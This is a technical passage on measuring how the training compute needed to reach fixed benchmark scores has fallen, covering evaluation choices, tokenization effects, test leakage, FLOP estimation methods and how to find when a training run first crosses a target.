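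Extending the lines much further is risky because the result is sensitive to the difference in their slopes. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the size of a large training run in 2023, and get a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the innovations they consider, most of it from the change from LSTM to Transformer. The total falls to 485-fold if the difference in slopes is 25% smaller than they measured and rises to 35,860-fold if it is 25% larger, even with the LSTM's loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP held at its measured value.

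The Transformer may not be the only innovation of this kind. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Gundlach and colleagues credit them with a constant 2-fold saving, based on earlier studies. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that found larger savings, one of 20-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP and the other of 7-fold at $10^{22}$. The studies disagree widely on the size of the saving, but in both it grew with compute.

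Scale dependence can also create the appearance of steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if mixture-of-experts Transformers grew every year but never changed in design, their efficiency relative to LSTMs would rise by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers would not rise. The gain over LSTMs grows because larger models reach lower losses, so each year's comparison uses a harder target. Holding the score fixed avoids this problem. The change from LSTM to Transformer then reduces the compute needed once, though the size of that reduction is valid only for that score.

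In real data, noise can hide any effect of the target. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed language models on a single capability scale and estimated how fast the compute needed fell within narrow bands of that scale. The estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold per year. They did not rise steadily with capability, and the two highest bands gave the slowest rate. Moving one band from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 changed the rate from 300-fold to 10-fold per year. Each band contained only 6 to 12 models, so the spread reflects the scarcity of data more than the effect of the target, and Ho and colleagues consider this method quite unreliable.

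### When two accuracy figures are comparable

Researchers can measure accuracy on the same benchmark in different ways. AlexNet's developers got their published 83.0% by averaging the network's predictions over ten crops of each image. Without the averaging, they got 81.7%. They also used images from the 2010 contest, whereas Hernandez and Brown scored their copy of AlexNet on single crops of the 2012 images. Setting the target at 83.0% and scoring later networks on single crops would hold those networks to a higher standard than AlexNet.

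Testing a language model involves many more choices. The tester may put solved examples ("shots") in the prompt before the question, and the usual number varies by benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses 5 for MMLU, 10 for HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and 25 for ARC Challenge (grade-school science questions). The tester must also decide how the model gives its answer. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. In the "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

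Whether models seem to have progressed can depend on the question format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models trained before and after November 2023, adjusting for training compute. With the multiple-choice format, the newer models scored about 12 points higher on ARC Challenge, 11 on HellaSwag and 7 on MMLU. With the cloze format, the difference on each benchmark was around one point or less and not statistically significant. A researcher tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed score would therefore see a substantial fall with the multiple-choice format and almost none with the cloze format.

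Published scores often mix these settings. When Ho and colleagues had several scores for a model, obtained under different conditions, they kept the highest. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it favours models that more people have tested.

The target score should also be well above chance, which is about 25% on a test with four options. A target of 27% would be almost useless, because a model with hardly any training might reach it by luck. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) reports that untrained models scored 22.95% on MMLU, because they always picked the first option, which was correct that often. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores $k + (1-k)/4$ on average. A score of 40% then means that it knows 20% of the answers, and 55% means that it knows 40%.

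### Perplexity and bits per byte

Many studies of language models use perplexity as the target instead of accuracy. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all $N$ tokens, and its perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

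A model that splits its probability evenly among 20 tokens at every step has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. The losses of 5.3 and 4.4 in the LSTM comparison correspond to perplexities of about 200 and 80, so both were very easy targets by the standards of current models.

Two models that predict a passage equally well can have different perplexities, because perplexity is an average per token and models split text into tokens differently. Suppose model X splits a 180-word English passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 20. That is $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits per token, or 1,080 bits for the whole passage. Model Y assigns the passage the same total probability but splits it into 200 tokens, so the same 1,080 bits come to 5.40 bits per token, which is a perplexity of 42. If the target were a perplexity of 30, X would count as having reached it and Y would not.

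| Unit | Number in the passage | Bits per unit | Perplexity per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X's tokens | 250 | 4.32 | 20 |
| Model Y's tokens | 200 | 5.40 | 42 |
| Words | 180 | 6.00 | 64 |
| Bytes | 1,000 | 1.08 | 2.1 |

The usual remedy is to divide by the number of bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer (the program that cuts up the text). *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

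$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

For model X this is $0.25 \times 2.996/0.693 = 1.08$, and for model Y it is $0.20 \times 3.745/0.693 = 1.08$. The conversion works because the total information in a text is the same however one divides it, which *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) expresses as an equation.

Two models' scores are comparable only if both models predict the same text, and older benchmarks often altered the text. The One Billion Word benchmark, which *Bridging the Gap* uses, replaces a small percentage of rare words with a single placeholder. Predicting that some rare word comes next is much easier than predicting which one. No conversion can make such a score comparable with one from the original text, because the score doesn't include the difficulty of predicting which rare word the placeholder replaced.

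Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends it, as is common, as independent of the tokenizer. They tested untrained models, which give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. On English web text, the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenizers with about 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte. The score varies because developers build tokenizers from real text and make common strings into single tokens, so even a model that guesses evenly among tokens assigns a higher probability to ordinary English.

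This seems mostly harmless when measuring a compute requirement, because the tokenizer is part of the method. If a better one lets a model reach the same bits per byte with less compute, that is a real saving. A bigger problem is that a model that sets a record for bits per byte may not set one for accuracy. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined one network design trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents. If better prediction meant better performance, the correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score would be strongly negative. It was −0.30 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, −0.28 and −0.22 on two programming tests, and +0.02 on a grammar test. Some of this weakness is noise, since the scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs.

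### Saturation and leaked questions

A score can also change meaning as a benchmark ages. According to Ho and colleagues, most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Errors in the answer key can put the real maximum below 100%. An old target well below the maximum still works if people keep testing models against it, but they tend to stop once a benchmark is too easy to be interesting. A target close to the maximum is worse, because a half-point difference may depend on a few faulty questions yet take a lot of compute to achieve.

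Test questions also leak into training data, because developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, some of which contain benchmark questions with their answers. According to research summarised in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit shortcuts, searching the training data for exact copies misses paraphrased questions and datasets derived from the benchmark. Some developers therefore check more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings.

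Leaks distort a compute requirement more than they distort an average over many models, because the requirement is a minimum. A single small model that has memorised the answers can set the record, and the error stays until a model that hasn't memorised them reaches the score with even less compute. The AlexNet series is at little risk because its networks learned only from ImageNet's own training images.

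### Training aimed at the benchmark

Developers can raise a score without using any test questions by training on material that resembles the test, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. Some developers add question-and-answer data to the main training run, and others try several data mixtures and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. These practices change what can be inferred from a given score, though they aren't cheating.

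To find out how much it matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 openly available models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same extra training, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, which took little compute compared with the original training. The lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. The newer models had also raised the best accuracy achieved for a given amount of compute, and the extra training reduced that improvement about sixfold.

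The extra training also produced a similar lead among older models. Those that received it beat those that did not by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. The cloze results suggest that the newer models had not memorised the answers, since memorisation should have helped in that format too. The newer models had mostly gained skill at multiple-choice questions.

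Extra training on practice examples can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a score. The older models' MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP before this training, and at $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP after 64,000 practice examples. The compute needed to score just above chance therefore fell roughly 23-fold, without any new architecture or better general training.

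Whether this counts as progress depends on the question. If the question is how much compute it takes to reach a given MMLU score, practice on similar questions is a legitimate way to reduce that amount, and the estimate should include the reduction. If the score is meant to measure broad knowledge, most of the apparent gain is illusory. However, the adjusted comparison may understate progress. Many of the newer models were small for their training compute and had trained on more text than is optimal, because small models take less compute to run. They still matched the older models, which suggests some real improvement in their training.

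Ho and colleagues looked for a similar effect across many benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as a likely target of optimisation if any of eight leading developers had published a score on it. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated each model's capability once from nine such benchmarks and once from ten that none of the eight had reported. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were on average 0.12 capability units higher, or about two and a half months of frontier progress. The difference was not statistically significant (p-values between 0.10 and 0.37), because random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced gaps as large.

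With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It would also miss any training that raises scores on both groups alike, such as general practice at answering exam questions. By Ho and colleagues' estimate of how capability rises with compute, 0.12 units corresponds to about a doubling of training compute. A constant bias of that size would not affect the estimated halving time, but a bias that grew over the years would make the compute requirement appear to fall faster than it did.

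## Reconstructing training compute from published papers

Some papers state how many operations a training run took. Where a paper doesn't, an outsider can estimate the number from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains both methods and recommends the first when a paper gives enough detail, because outsiders rarely know what fraction of the chips' peak speed a training run achieved.

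### Counting operations

In an ordinary layer of a neural network, each parameter is the strength of a connection between one input and one output. The computer multiplies the input by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. A network with $N$ parameters therefore needs about $2N$ FLOP to process one token in a forward pass.

The backward pass costs about twice as much. For each layer, the computer has to work out how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that result. Each of these takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass needs $4N$ and the two passes together need $6N$. For $D$ training tokens,

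$$C \approx 6ND$$

Adjusting the parameters adds very little, because it happens only once per batch of examples.

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, since European law puts extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. One of its examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

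$$6 \times (3.8 \times 10^9) \times (3.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.5 \times 10^{22}\text{ FLOP}$$

The factor of 6 is approximate. The first layer has no layer before it, so its backward pass takes only as many operations as its forward pass. Each parameter that developers hold fixed while training the rest of a model takes 4 operations per token instead of 6, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission. Dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, usually doesn't reduce the number of operations, because the software multiplies those units by zero instead of skipping them.

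$D$ is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. Another of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. Its training took about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Using only the dataset size for $D$ would give a figure 164 times too low.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to the compute used by image classifiers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture and uses the same parameters at every position. The first layer of AlexNet, in the version that comes with PyTorch, has 64 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 parameters, about 23,000 in total. It applies them at 55 × 55 positions, which takes 70 million multiplications and as many additions. Estimating compute therefore requires counting connections layer by layer. AlexNet's layers add up to 0.71 billion multiplications per image,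 about 12 times its number of parameters.

Formulas for estimating training compute are worth checking before use. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives the compute for a forward pass through a convolutional layer as $2H^2W^2CD/S^2$, for an image of height $H$ and width $W$ with $C$ channels, and $D$ filters that move $S$ pixels at a time. The correct expression is $2K^2HWCD/S^2$, where $K$ is the width of a filter. Epoch AI's older guide gives the correct expression in a table but uses the wrong one in a worked example with 5 × 5 filters on 400 × 400 images. This makes the estimated compute 6,400 times too high for the layer and about 700 times too high for the whole network.

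### Attention and long texts

The $6ND$ rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with earlier ones. The omitted part involves no parameters and grows with the context length, the amount of text the model reads at once.

In a standard Transformer that represents each token as $d$ numbers, a layer has about $12d^2$ parameters, so its forward pass takes $24d^2$ operations per token. In a context of $n$ tokens, each token has on average $n/2$ others before it. Comparing it with them and combining the results takes about $2nd$ further operations. Attention therefore adds a fraction

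$$\frac{2nd}{24d^2} = \frac{n}{12d}$$

to the cost. (The Commission compares $n/12$ with the number of parameters, where it should compare it with $d$. As printed, the test would approve the simple rule for almost any model.)

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has $d = 16{,}384$. The context was about 8,000 tokens for most of its training, which adds 4%, and 131,000 tokens for about 5% of its training, which adds 67%. The average is about 7%, which agrees well with the difference Erben and colleagues report between the simple rule ($3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP) and a detailed count ($4.06 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP). An error of this size hardly matters here, though it would grow if developers did most of their training on very long texts.

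### Sparse models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only its active parameters on each token, so only those belong in the formula. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, from April 2025, uses about a ninth of its parameters on each token, so counting all of them would overstate its training compute about ninefold. The company's earlier Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, uses all of its parameters on every token, so all of them count.

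| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute from total parameters (FLOP) | Compute from active parameters (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²³ |

The two runs appear to have used about the same compute if $N$ counts all parameters, but the newer run used only one-eleventh as much if $N$ counts just the active ones. Nearly all of the measured saving in compute therefore depends on using the right $N$. The newer model also gets better benchmark scores when it reasons step by step before answering.

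Neither figure includes the fine-tuning that followed the main run. Adding a rough 10% for it gives $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ and $7.8 \times 10^{23}$, and the ratio is still 11. Adding it to only one model would slightly distort the ratio.

### Hardware time

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

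Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieved. Epoch AI works through the example of Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one V100, an Nvidia chip, running for 2,500 days. The chip's peak speed is $125 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. OpenAI didn't report the utilisation, so Epoch AI assumed 30%:

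$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times (125 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21}\text{ FLOP}$$

Chips run below their peak speed because they wait for data from memory and from other chips, and because some calculations can't start until others finish. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% of peak for large language models and 40% for other networks, based on a mixture of measurements and other people's guesses. Its own tests of convolutional networks on single chips gave 30% to 75%. For large language models, published figures include 25% for GPT-3, 43% to 52% for a team that was trying hard to raise the percentage, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Within that range, a guess of 35% would be off by a factor of at most 1.75, which is tolerable.

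Getting the number format wrong can cause a larger error. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and going from 16 bits to 8 typically doubles the peak speed. When a paper doesn't give the format, Epoch AI assumes 32 bits for work before 2019 and 16 bits for large models from companies, which have engineers to tune their training runs. It also asked a few PhD students, most of whom had not tried to optimise their runs. Another possible error is using the wrong peak speed from a chip's data sheet, which may also list a higher one that applies only when many of a network's parameters are zero.

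When a paper doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI uses the average peak speed of the chips in other papers from the same year, unless it can infer the chip from the developer's identity. Google, for example, mostly uses its own chips.

Hardware time has the advantage of capturing all the work the chips did, however unusual the training method, but it can also capture too much. The Commission estimates the compute for a language model with 1 billion parameters from 370,000 hours on H100 chips, with a peak speed of $989 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second. Assuming 50% utilisation, it gets $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. By the $6ND$ rule, a model of that size would need 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, while the largest token count among the Commission's other examples is 36 trillion. Either utilisation was far below 50% or the chips spent much of the time on something other than training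 this model.

### Comparing the two methods

Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models for which it had enough information, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. The gap can be wider, as it is for Transformer (big), the larger of the two original Transformers.

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of the larger Transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" from its published design. The model represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers and has six pairs of layers, each with three attention blocks and two fully connected blocks. A final layer chooses among 30,000 possible tokens. A forward pass takes $3.1 \times 10^8$ FLOP per token, and the backward pass is counted as twice that. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens, for a total of $7.0 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP.

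That count is somewhat too low because Epoch AI's formula for an attention block uses 64 as the input size, but each part of the block receives all 1,024 numbers. Correcting this raises the forward pass to $4.2 \times 10^8$ FLOP per token and the total to $9.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. The $6ND$ rule, with the model's 213 million parameters, gives $9.6 \times 10^{18}$.

"Attention Is All You Need" reports a much higher figure, $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which Hernandez and Brown used in their comparison of translation systems. The paper multiplies 8 chips by 3.5 days by $9.5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second, which is close to the chip's peak speed and so assumes nearly full utilisation. Dividing the operation count by the paper's figure gives a utilisation of about 40%, which is ordinary, so the two methods agree once the hardware estimate allows for this utilisation.

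A rough check also works for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the chips would need 68 days to perform $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues say large training runs usually last. But an outsider who knew only the number of chips would have to allow for anything from 60 days at 20% utilisation to 120 days at 60%, or $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

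Epoch AI tried several software tools that count operations automatically and found that they handled the forward pass well enough but gave wrong counts for the backward pass.

The two methods agree, which shows that neither is far off when the published details are correct. Comparing their estimates with figures that developers disclosed later would be a stronger test, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a large set of models.

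### The units in the ImageNet study

The appendix to Hernandez and Brown lists the compute that each of their 16 networks needed to match AlexNet. The column is labeled "teraflop/s-days" and gives 266.1 for AlexNet and 6.0 for EfficientNet-b0. A formula below the table multiplies epochs, operations per image and images per epoch. For AlexNet this gives $8.9 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, or 1.03 teraflop/s-days, rather than the 266.1 in the table.

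The entries make sense once the formula includes the factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes. AlexNet's total is then the $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP worked out earlier, or $266.1 \times 10^{15}$, and EfficientNet-b0's is

$$3 \times 4 \times (0.39 \times 10^9) \times (1.28 \times 10^6) = 6.0 \times 10^{15}$$

The column is therefore in units of $10^{15}$ FLOP. A reader who relied on the heading would calculate AlexNet's compute as $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which is 86 times too high. The ratio between the two networks is 44 in any unit.

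Another problem with the table is that its "gigaflops" must count each multiplication and its addition as one operation. It lists 0.77 gigaflops per image for a forward pass through AlexNet, whose layers need 0.71 billion multiplications and about as many additions. The small remainder probably comes from minor steps. This way of counting also explains why the energy survey mentioned earlier gives nearly twice as many operations.

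Both conventions are common. Epoch AI counts a multiply-add as two FLOP because chip makers do so when they state peak speeds. By that convention, matching AlexNet's score in 2012 took about $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, twice the published total. The other networks in the study appear to follow the same convention as AlexNet, so the 44-fold fall would not change. But a researcher who compared AlexNet's figure from this table with Epoch AI's figure for a newer network would underestimate the fall by half.

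### When errors cancel

Many of these errors change an estimate by a known factor.

| Error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Counting a multiply-add as one operation | Half the true figure |
| Leaving out the backward pass | One third |
| Using total parameters for a sparse model | 9 times too high for Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Using the size of the dataset when training repeated it | Too low by the number of epochs |
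| Using the 16-bit peak speed for a run with 8-bit numbers | Half |
| Counting results that the chips recomputed to save memory | Up to a third too high |
| Including chip time lost to restarts, if that was 20% of the total | A quarter too high |

An error that multiplies both compute figures by the same factor doesn't affect their ratio or the halving time, but an error in only one figure changes the ratio by the same factor. If a different counting convention had doubled EfficientNet's operations but not AlexNet's, the 44-fold fall would have become 22-fold, and the halving time 19 months instead of 15. If it had halved EfficientNet's operations instead, the fall would have been 88-fold and the halving time 13 months.

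Hernandez and Brown report a 9-fold fall in training compute for translation between GNMT and Transformer (big). Both compute figures come from "Attention Is All You Need", which assumes nearly full hardware utilisation for both systems. The figures are therefore too high, but their ratio is about right if real utilisation was similar.

The 61-fold fall from Seq2Seq to the smaller Transformer (base) relies on a Transformer figure of $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, which assumes nearly full hardware utilisation. The Seq2Seq figure comes from an earlier OpenAI analysis, which assumed 33% utilisation wherever it relied on hardware time. Transformer (base) had 65 million parameters and trained on 2.5 billion tokens, so the $6ND$ rule gives about $1.0 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. With that figure, the fall is about 200-fold and the halving time is a little under five months instead of six.

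Errors that change gradually are harder to notice. Suppose a researcher assumes 30% utilisation for every model, while the real figure rises from 25% to 50% over four years. The old model's estimated compute would be 1.2 times its true value, and the new model's would be 0.6 times. A real 16-fold fall would then look like a 32-fold fall, and a 12-month halving time would look like 9.6 months. Longer contexts could have a similar effect, because the $6ND$ rule would leave out a larger share of the compute in recent models than in old ones.

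Sources also differ on whether an operation on less precise numbers should count in full. Epoch AI and the Commission count all operations equally. Erben and colleagues suggest, based on the energy each operation uses, that the factor of 6 might fall to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in about one bit. Energy is a reasonable measure of cost, but it isn't a count of operations, and mixing the two would create an apparent 38-fold saving unrelated to how many operations the model needed.

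### Confidence grades

Epoch AI grades the training compute estimates in its database as Confident, Likely or Speculative, which correspond to 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 in either direction, respectively. An estimate is still Confident if the paper gives the chips and training time but not the utilisation. Epoch AI gives MedBERT, a medical language model, as an example of a Likely estimate. It was trained for a week on one V100, but its developers didn't report the number format, which could change the estimate 4-fold. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time.

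A halving time depends on the ratio of two estimates, and that ratio is more uncertain than either estimate. The table below assumes that the two errors are independent.

| Grade of both estimates | 90% interval for each | 90% interval for their ratio | What a measured 10-fold fall could really be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Factor of 4.7 | A 2-fold to 47-fold fall |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Factor of 26 | A 2.6-fold rise to a 260-fold fall |
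| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Factor of 130 | A 13-fold rise to a 1,300-fold fall |

If the 10-fold fall took one year, two Confident estimates would put the halving time between 2 and 11 months, and two Likely estimates could not establish that compute had fallen at all. Over three years at the same pace, compute would fall 1,000-fold, and two Confident estimates would narrow the halving time to between 3 and 4.7 months. These intervals may be too wide for many models, since the uncertainty is much less than a factor of 3 when a paper states both parameters and tokens. However, picking the lowest-compute model at each date favours models whose compute has been underestimated.

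When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating score to training compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's scores. These estimates are useless for measuring how much compute a score requires, because they assume the relationship being measured. If a model reached its score with a tenth of the usual compute, the method would still assign it the usual amount. Epoch AI labels these estimates and tells researchers to exclude them when studying how scores relate to compute.

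### What developers disclose

Reconstructing training compute depends on what developers publish, and they have been publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies revealed least about.

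Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, which in 2025 used new questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, which had one of the three highest scores, disclosed training compute of $6.00 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its Gemini 2.5 report late.

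Developers who publish a model's parameters don't always disclose how they trained it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download their models, yet Wan and colleagues gave them an average score of only 30. Readers can get the parameter count $N$ from a downloaded model, but not the number of training tokens $D$.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied the $6ND$ rule to 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Their main source, a public leaderboard, listed parameter counts but not training token counts, so they searched developers' pages and papers for the token counts by hand. Many of the models were modified versions of others. On the leaderboard, 770 entries came from 211 base models, so a wrong token count for one base model can affect several entries.

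For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that guesses the undisclosed sizes of models. One of these was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, estimated at about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Their finding that the compute of the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold depends on this estimate. If the estimate is ten times too high, the growth was about 500-fold. The main patterns held when they repeated the analysis without those 16 models, but they could not check the estimates.

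Developers know their own training compute much better than outsiders do, and the European Commission expects them to estimate it to within 30%. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from them and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it has to protect their trade secrets, so the figures it collects may never reach the researchers who measure compute requirements.

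## Estimating when in a training run a model first reaches the target

Even an exact figure for a training run usually covers more compute than the method needs. A newer model typically passes an old target partway through its run, and only the compute up to that first crossing should count. If a run used $C_{\text{run}}$ in total and reached the target after a fraction $f$ of that compute, then

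$$C_{\text{cross}} = f \times C_{\text{run}}$$

and counting the whole run overstates the compute by a factor of $1/f$.

In the ImageNet study, ShuffleNet v2 trained on a 90-epoch schedule but matched AlexNet after 20 epochs. Counting all 90 epochs for both networks would reduce the measured compute saving from 25-fold to 5.5-fold, which is the saving in arithmetic per image alone. The halving time over the 73 months between the two networks would rise from 16 months to 30. GoogLeNet would seem to need 2.6 times as much compute as AlexNet, when it really needed 4.3 times less.

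*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), a study of how networks learn algorithms, formally defines the crossing as the first tested checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) whose accuracy is at or above the threshold, even if accuracy later drops below it. A run that never reaches the threshold has no crossing time.

This definition rounds the crossing up to the next test. Hernandez and Brown give crossings in whole epochs, so EfficientNet-b0, listed at 4 epochs, could have reached the target at any point from just over 3 epochs to 4. At just over 3, the gain over AlexNet would be almost 59-fold instead of 44-fold, and the halving time would be 14.3 months instead of 15.4. Rounding hardly matters for AlexNet because it took 90 epochs.

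### Ways to find the crossing

The most direct way to estimate when a model first reaches the target is to retrain it and test it at regular intervals, as Hernandez and Brown did for 15 networks. This requires public code and enough compute to repeat the run at least until the model reaches the target. It also assumes that the copy learns at the same pace as the original.

A published learning curve, which plots score against training steps, can give the same information without retraining. If the developers haven't published one, they may supply the relevant point when asked. Hernandez and Brown learned when EfficientNet and the Transformer first reached the target by asking their developers. EfficientNet's developer also ran an extra experiment that shortened warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, from the usual five epochs to one.

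A share of a run's steps equals the same share of its compute only if every step uses the same amount of compute. Some entries to the DawnBench contest trained on small images first and larger ones later, so halfway through their steps they had used less than half their compute.

Another approach is to interpolate between finished models of different sizes from one family. *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes five Romanian language models with between 160 million and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens. On questions about Romanian matters, the 3.2-billion-parameter model scored 67.4% and the 6-billion-parameter model scored 69.9%. By the $6ND$ rule, training them took $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ and $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, respectively. For a target of 68.5%, a straight line between the two points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives about $3.3 \times 10^{21}$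 FLOP. Using the larger model's training compute as the estimate would overstate this by about 40%.

Interpolation assumes that a model of the intermediate size, trained with the same recipe, would fall on the line. It also requires score differences larger than the noise. The whole test has 1,000 questions, so each model's score has a sampling error of at least 1.5 points, which is more than half the gap between the scores.

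The remaining method is to fit a curve relating score to compute across many models, then solve it for the compute at the target. The equation Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to ImageNet results gives the compute for any accuracy and year. Of these methods, only curve fitting can estimate the compute for an old design that never reached the target, but Erdil and Besiroglu warn against trusting their equation far outside the range of their data.

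Small errors in accuracy can change the compute estimate considerably. For a 2012 network trained on AlexNet's images, raising the target from 60% to 61% top-1 accuracy increases the estimate 1.4-fold, and going from 76% to 77% increases it 2.2-fold. Individual models also scatter around the curve by about 3 points at 60% accuracy, which corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in compute. The curve describes a typical model of its year, but the compute requirement depends on the model that needs the least compute to reach the target.

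### The translation results

Hernandez and Brown's results for translation depend on crossings that the Transformer's developers supplied. Transformer (base) used $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP in its full run and matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. Seq2Seq had used $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so the gain is

$$\frac{4.0 \times 10^{19}}{0.20 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 61$$

Transformer (big) used $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and matched GNMT about 68% of the way through:

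$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{20}}{0.68 \times 2.3 \times 10^{19}} \approx 9$$

The Go estimate uses the same method. AlphaZero's full run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of the run's 700,000 steps.

| Comparison | Share of run before crossing | Gain using the whole run | Gain using the crossing | Halving time using the whole run | Halving time using the crossing |
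|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq to Transformer (base) | 20% | 12-fold | 61-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| GNMT to Transformer (big) | 68% | 6-fold | 9-fold | 4.6 months | 3.8 months |
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 56% | 4.4-fold | 7.9-fold | 5.6 months | 4.0 months |

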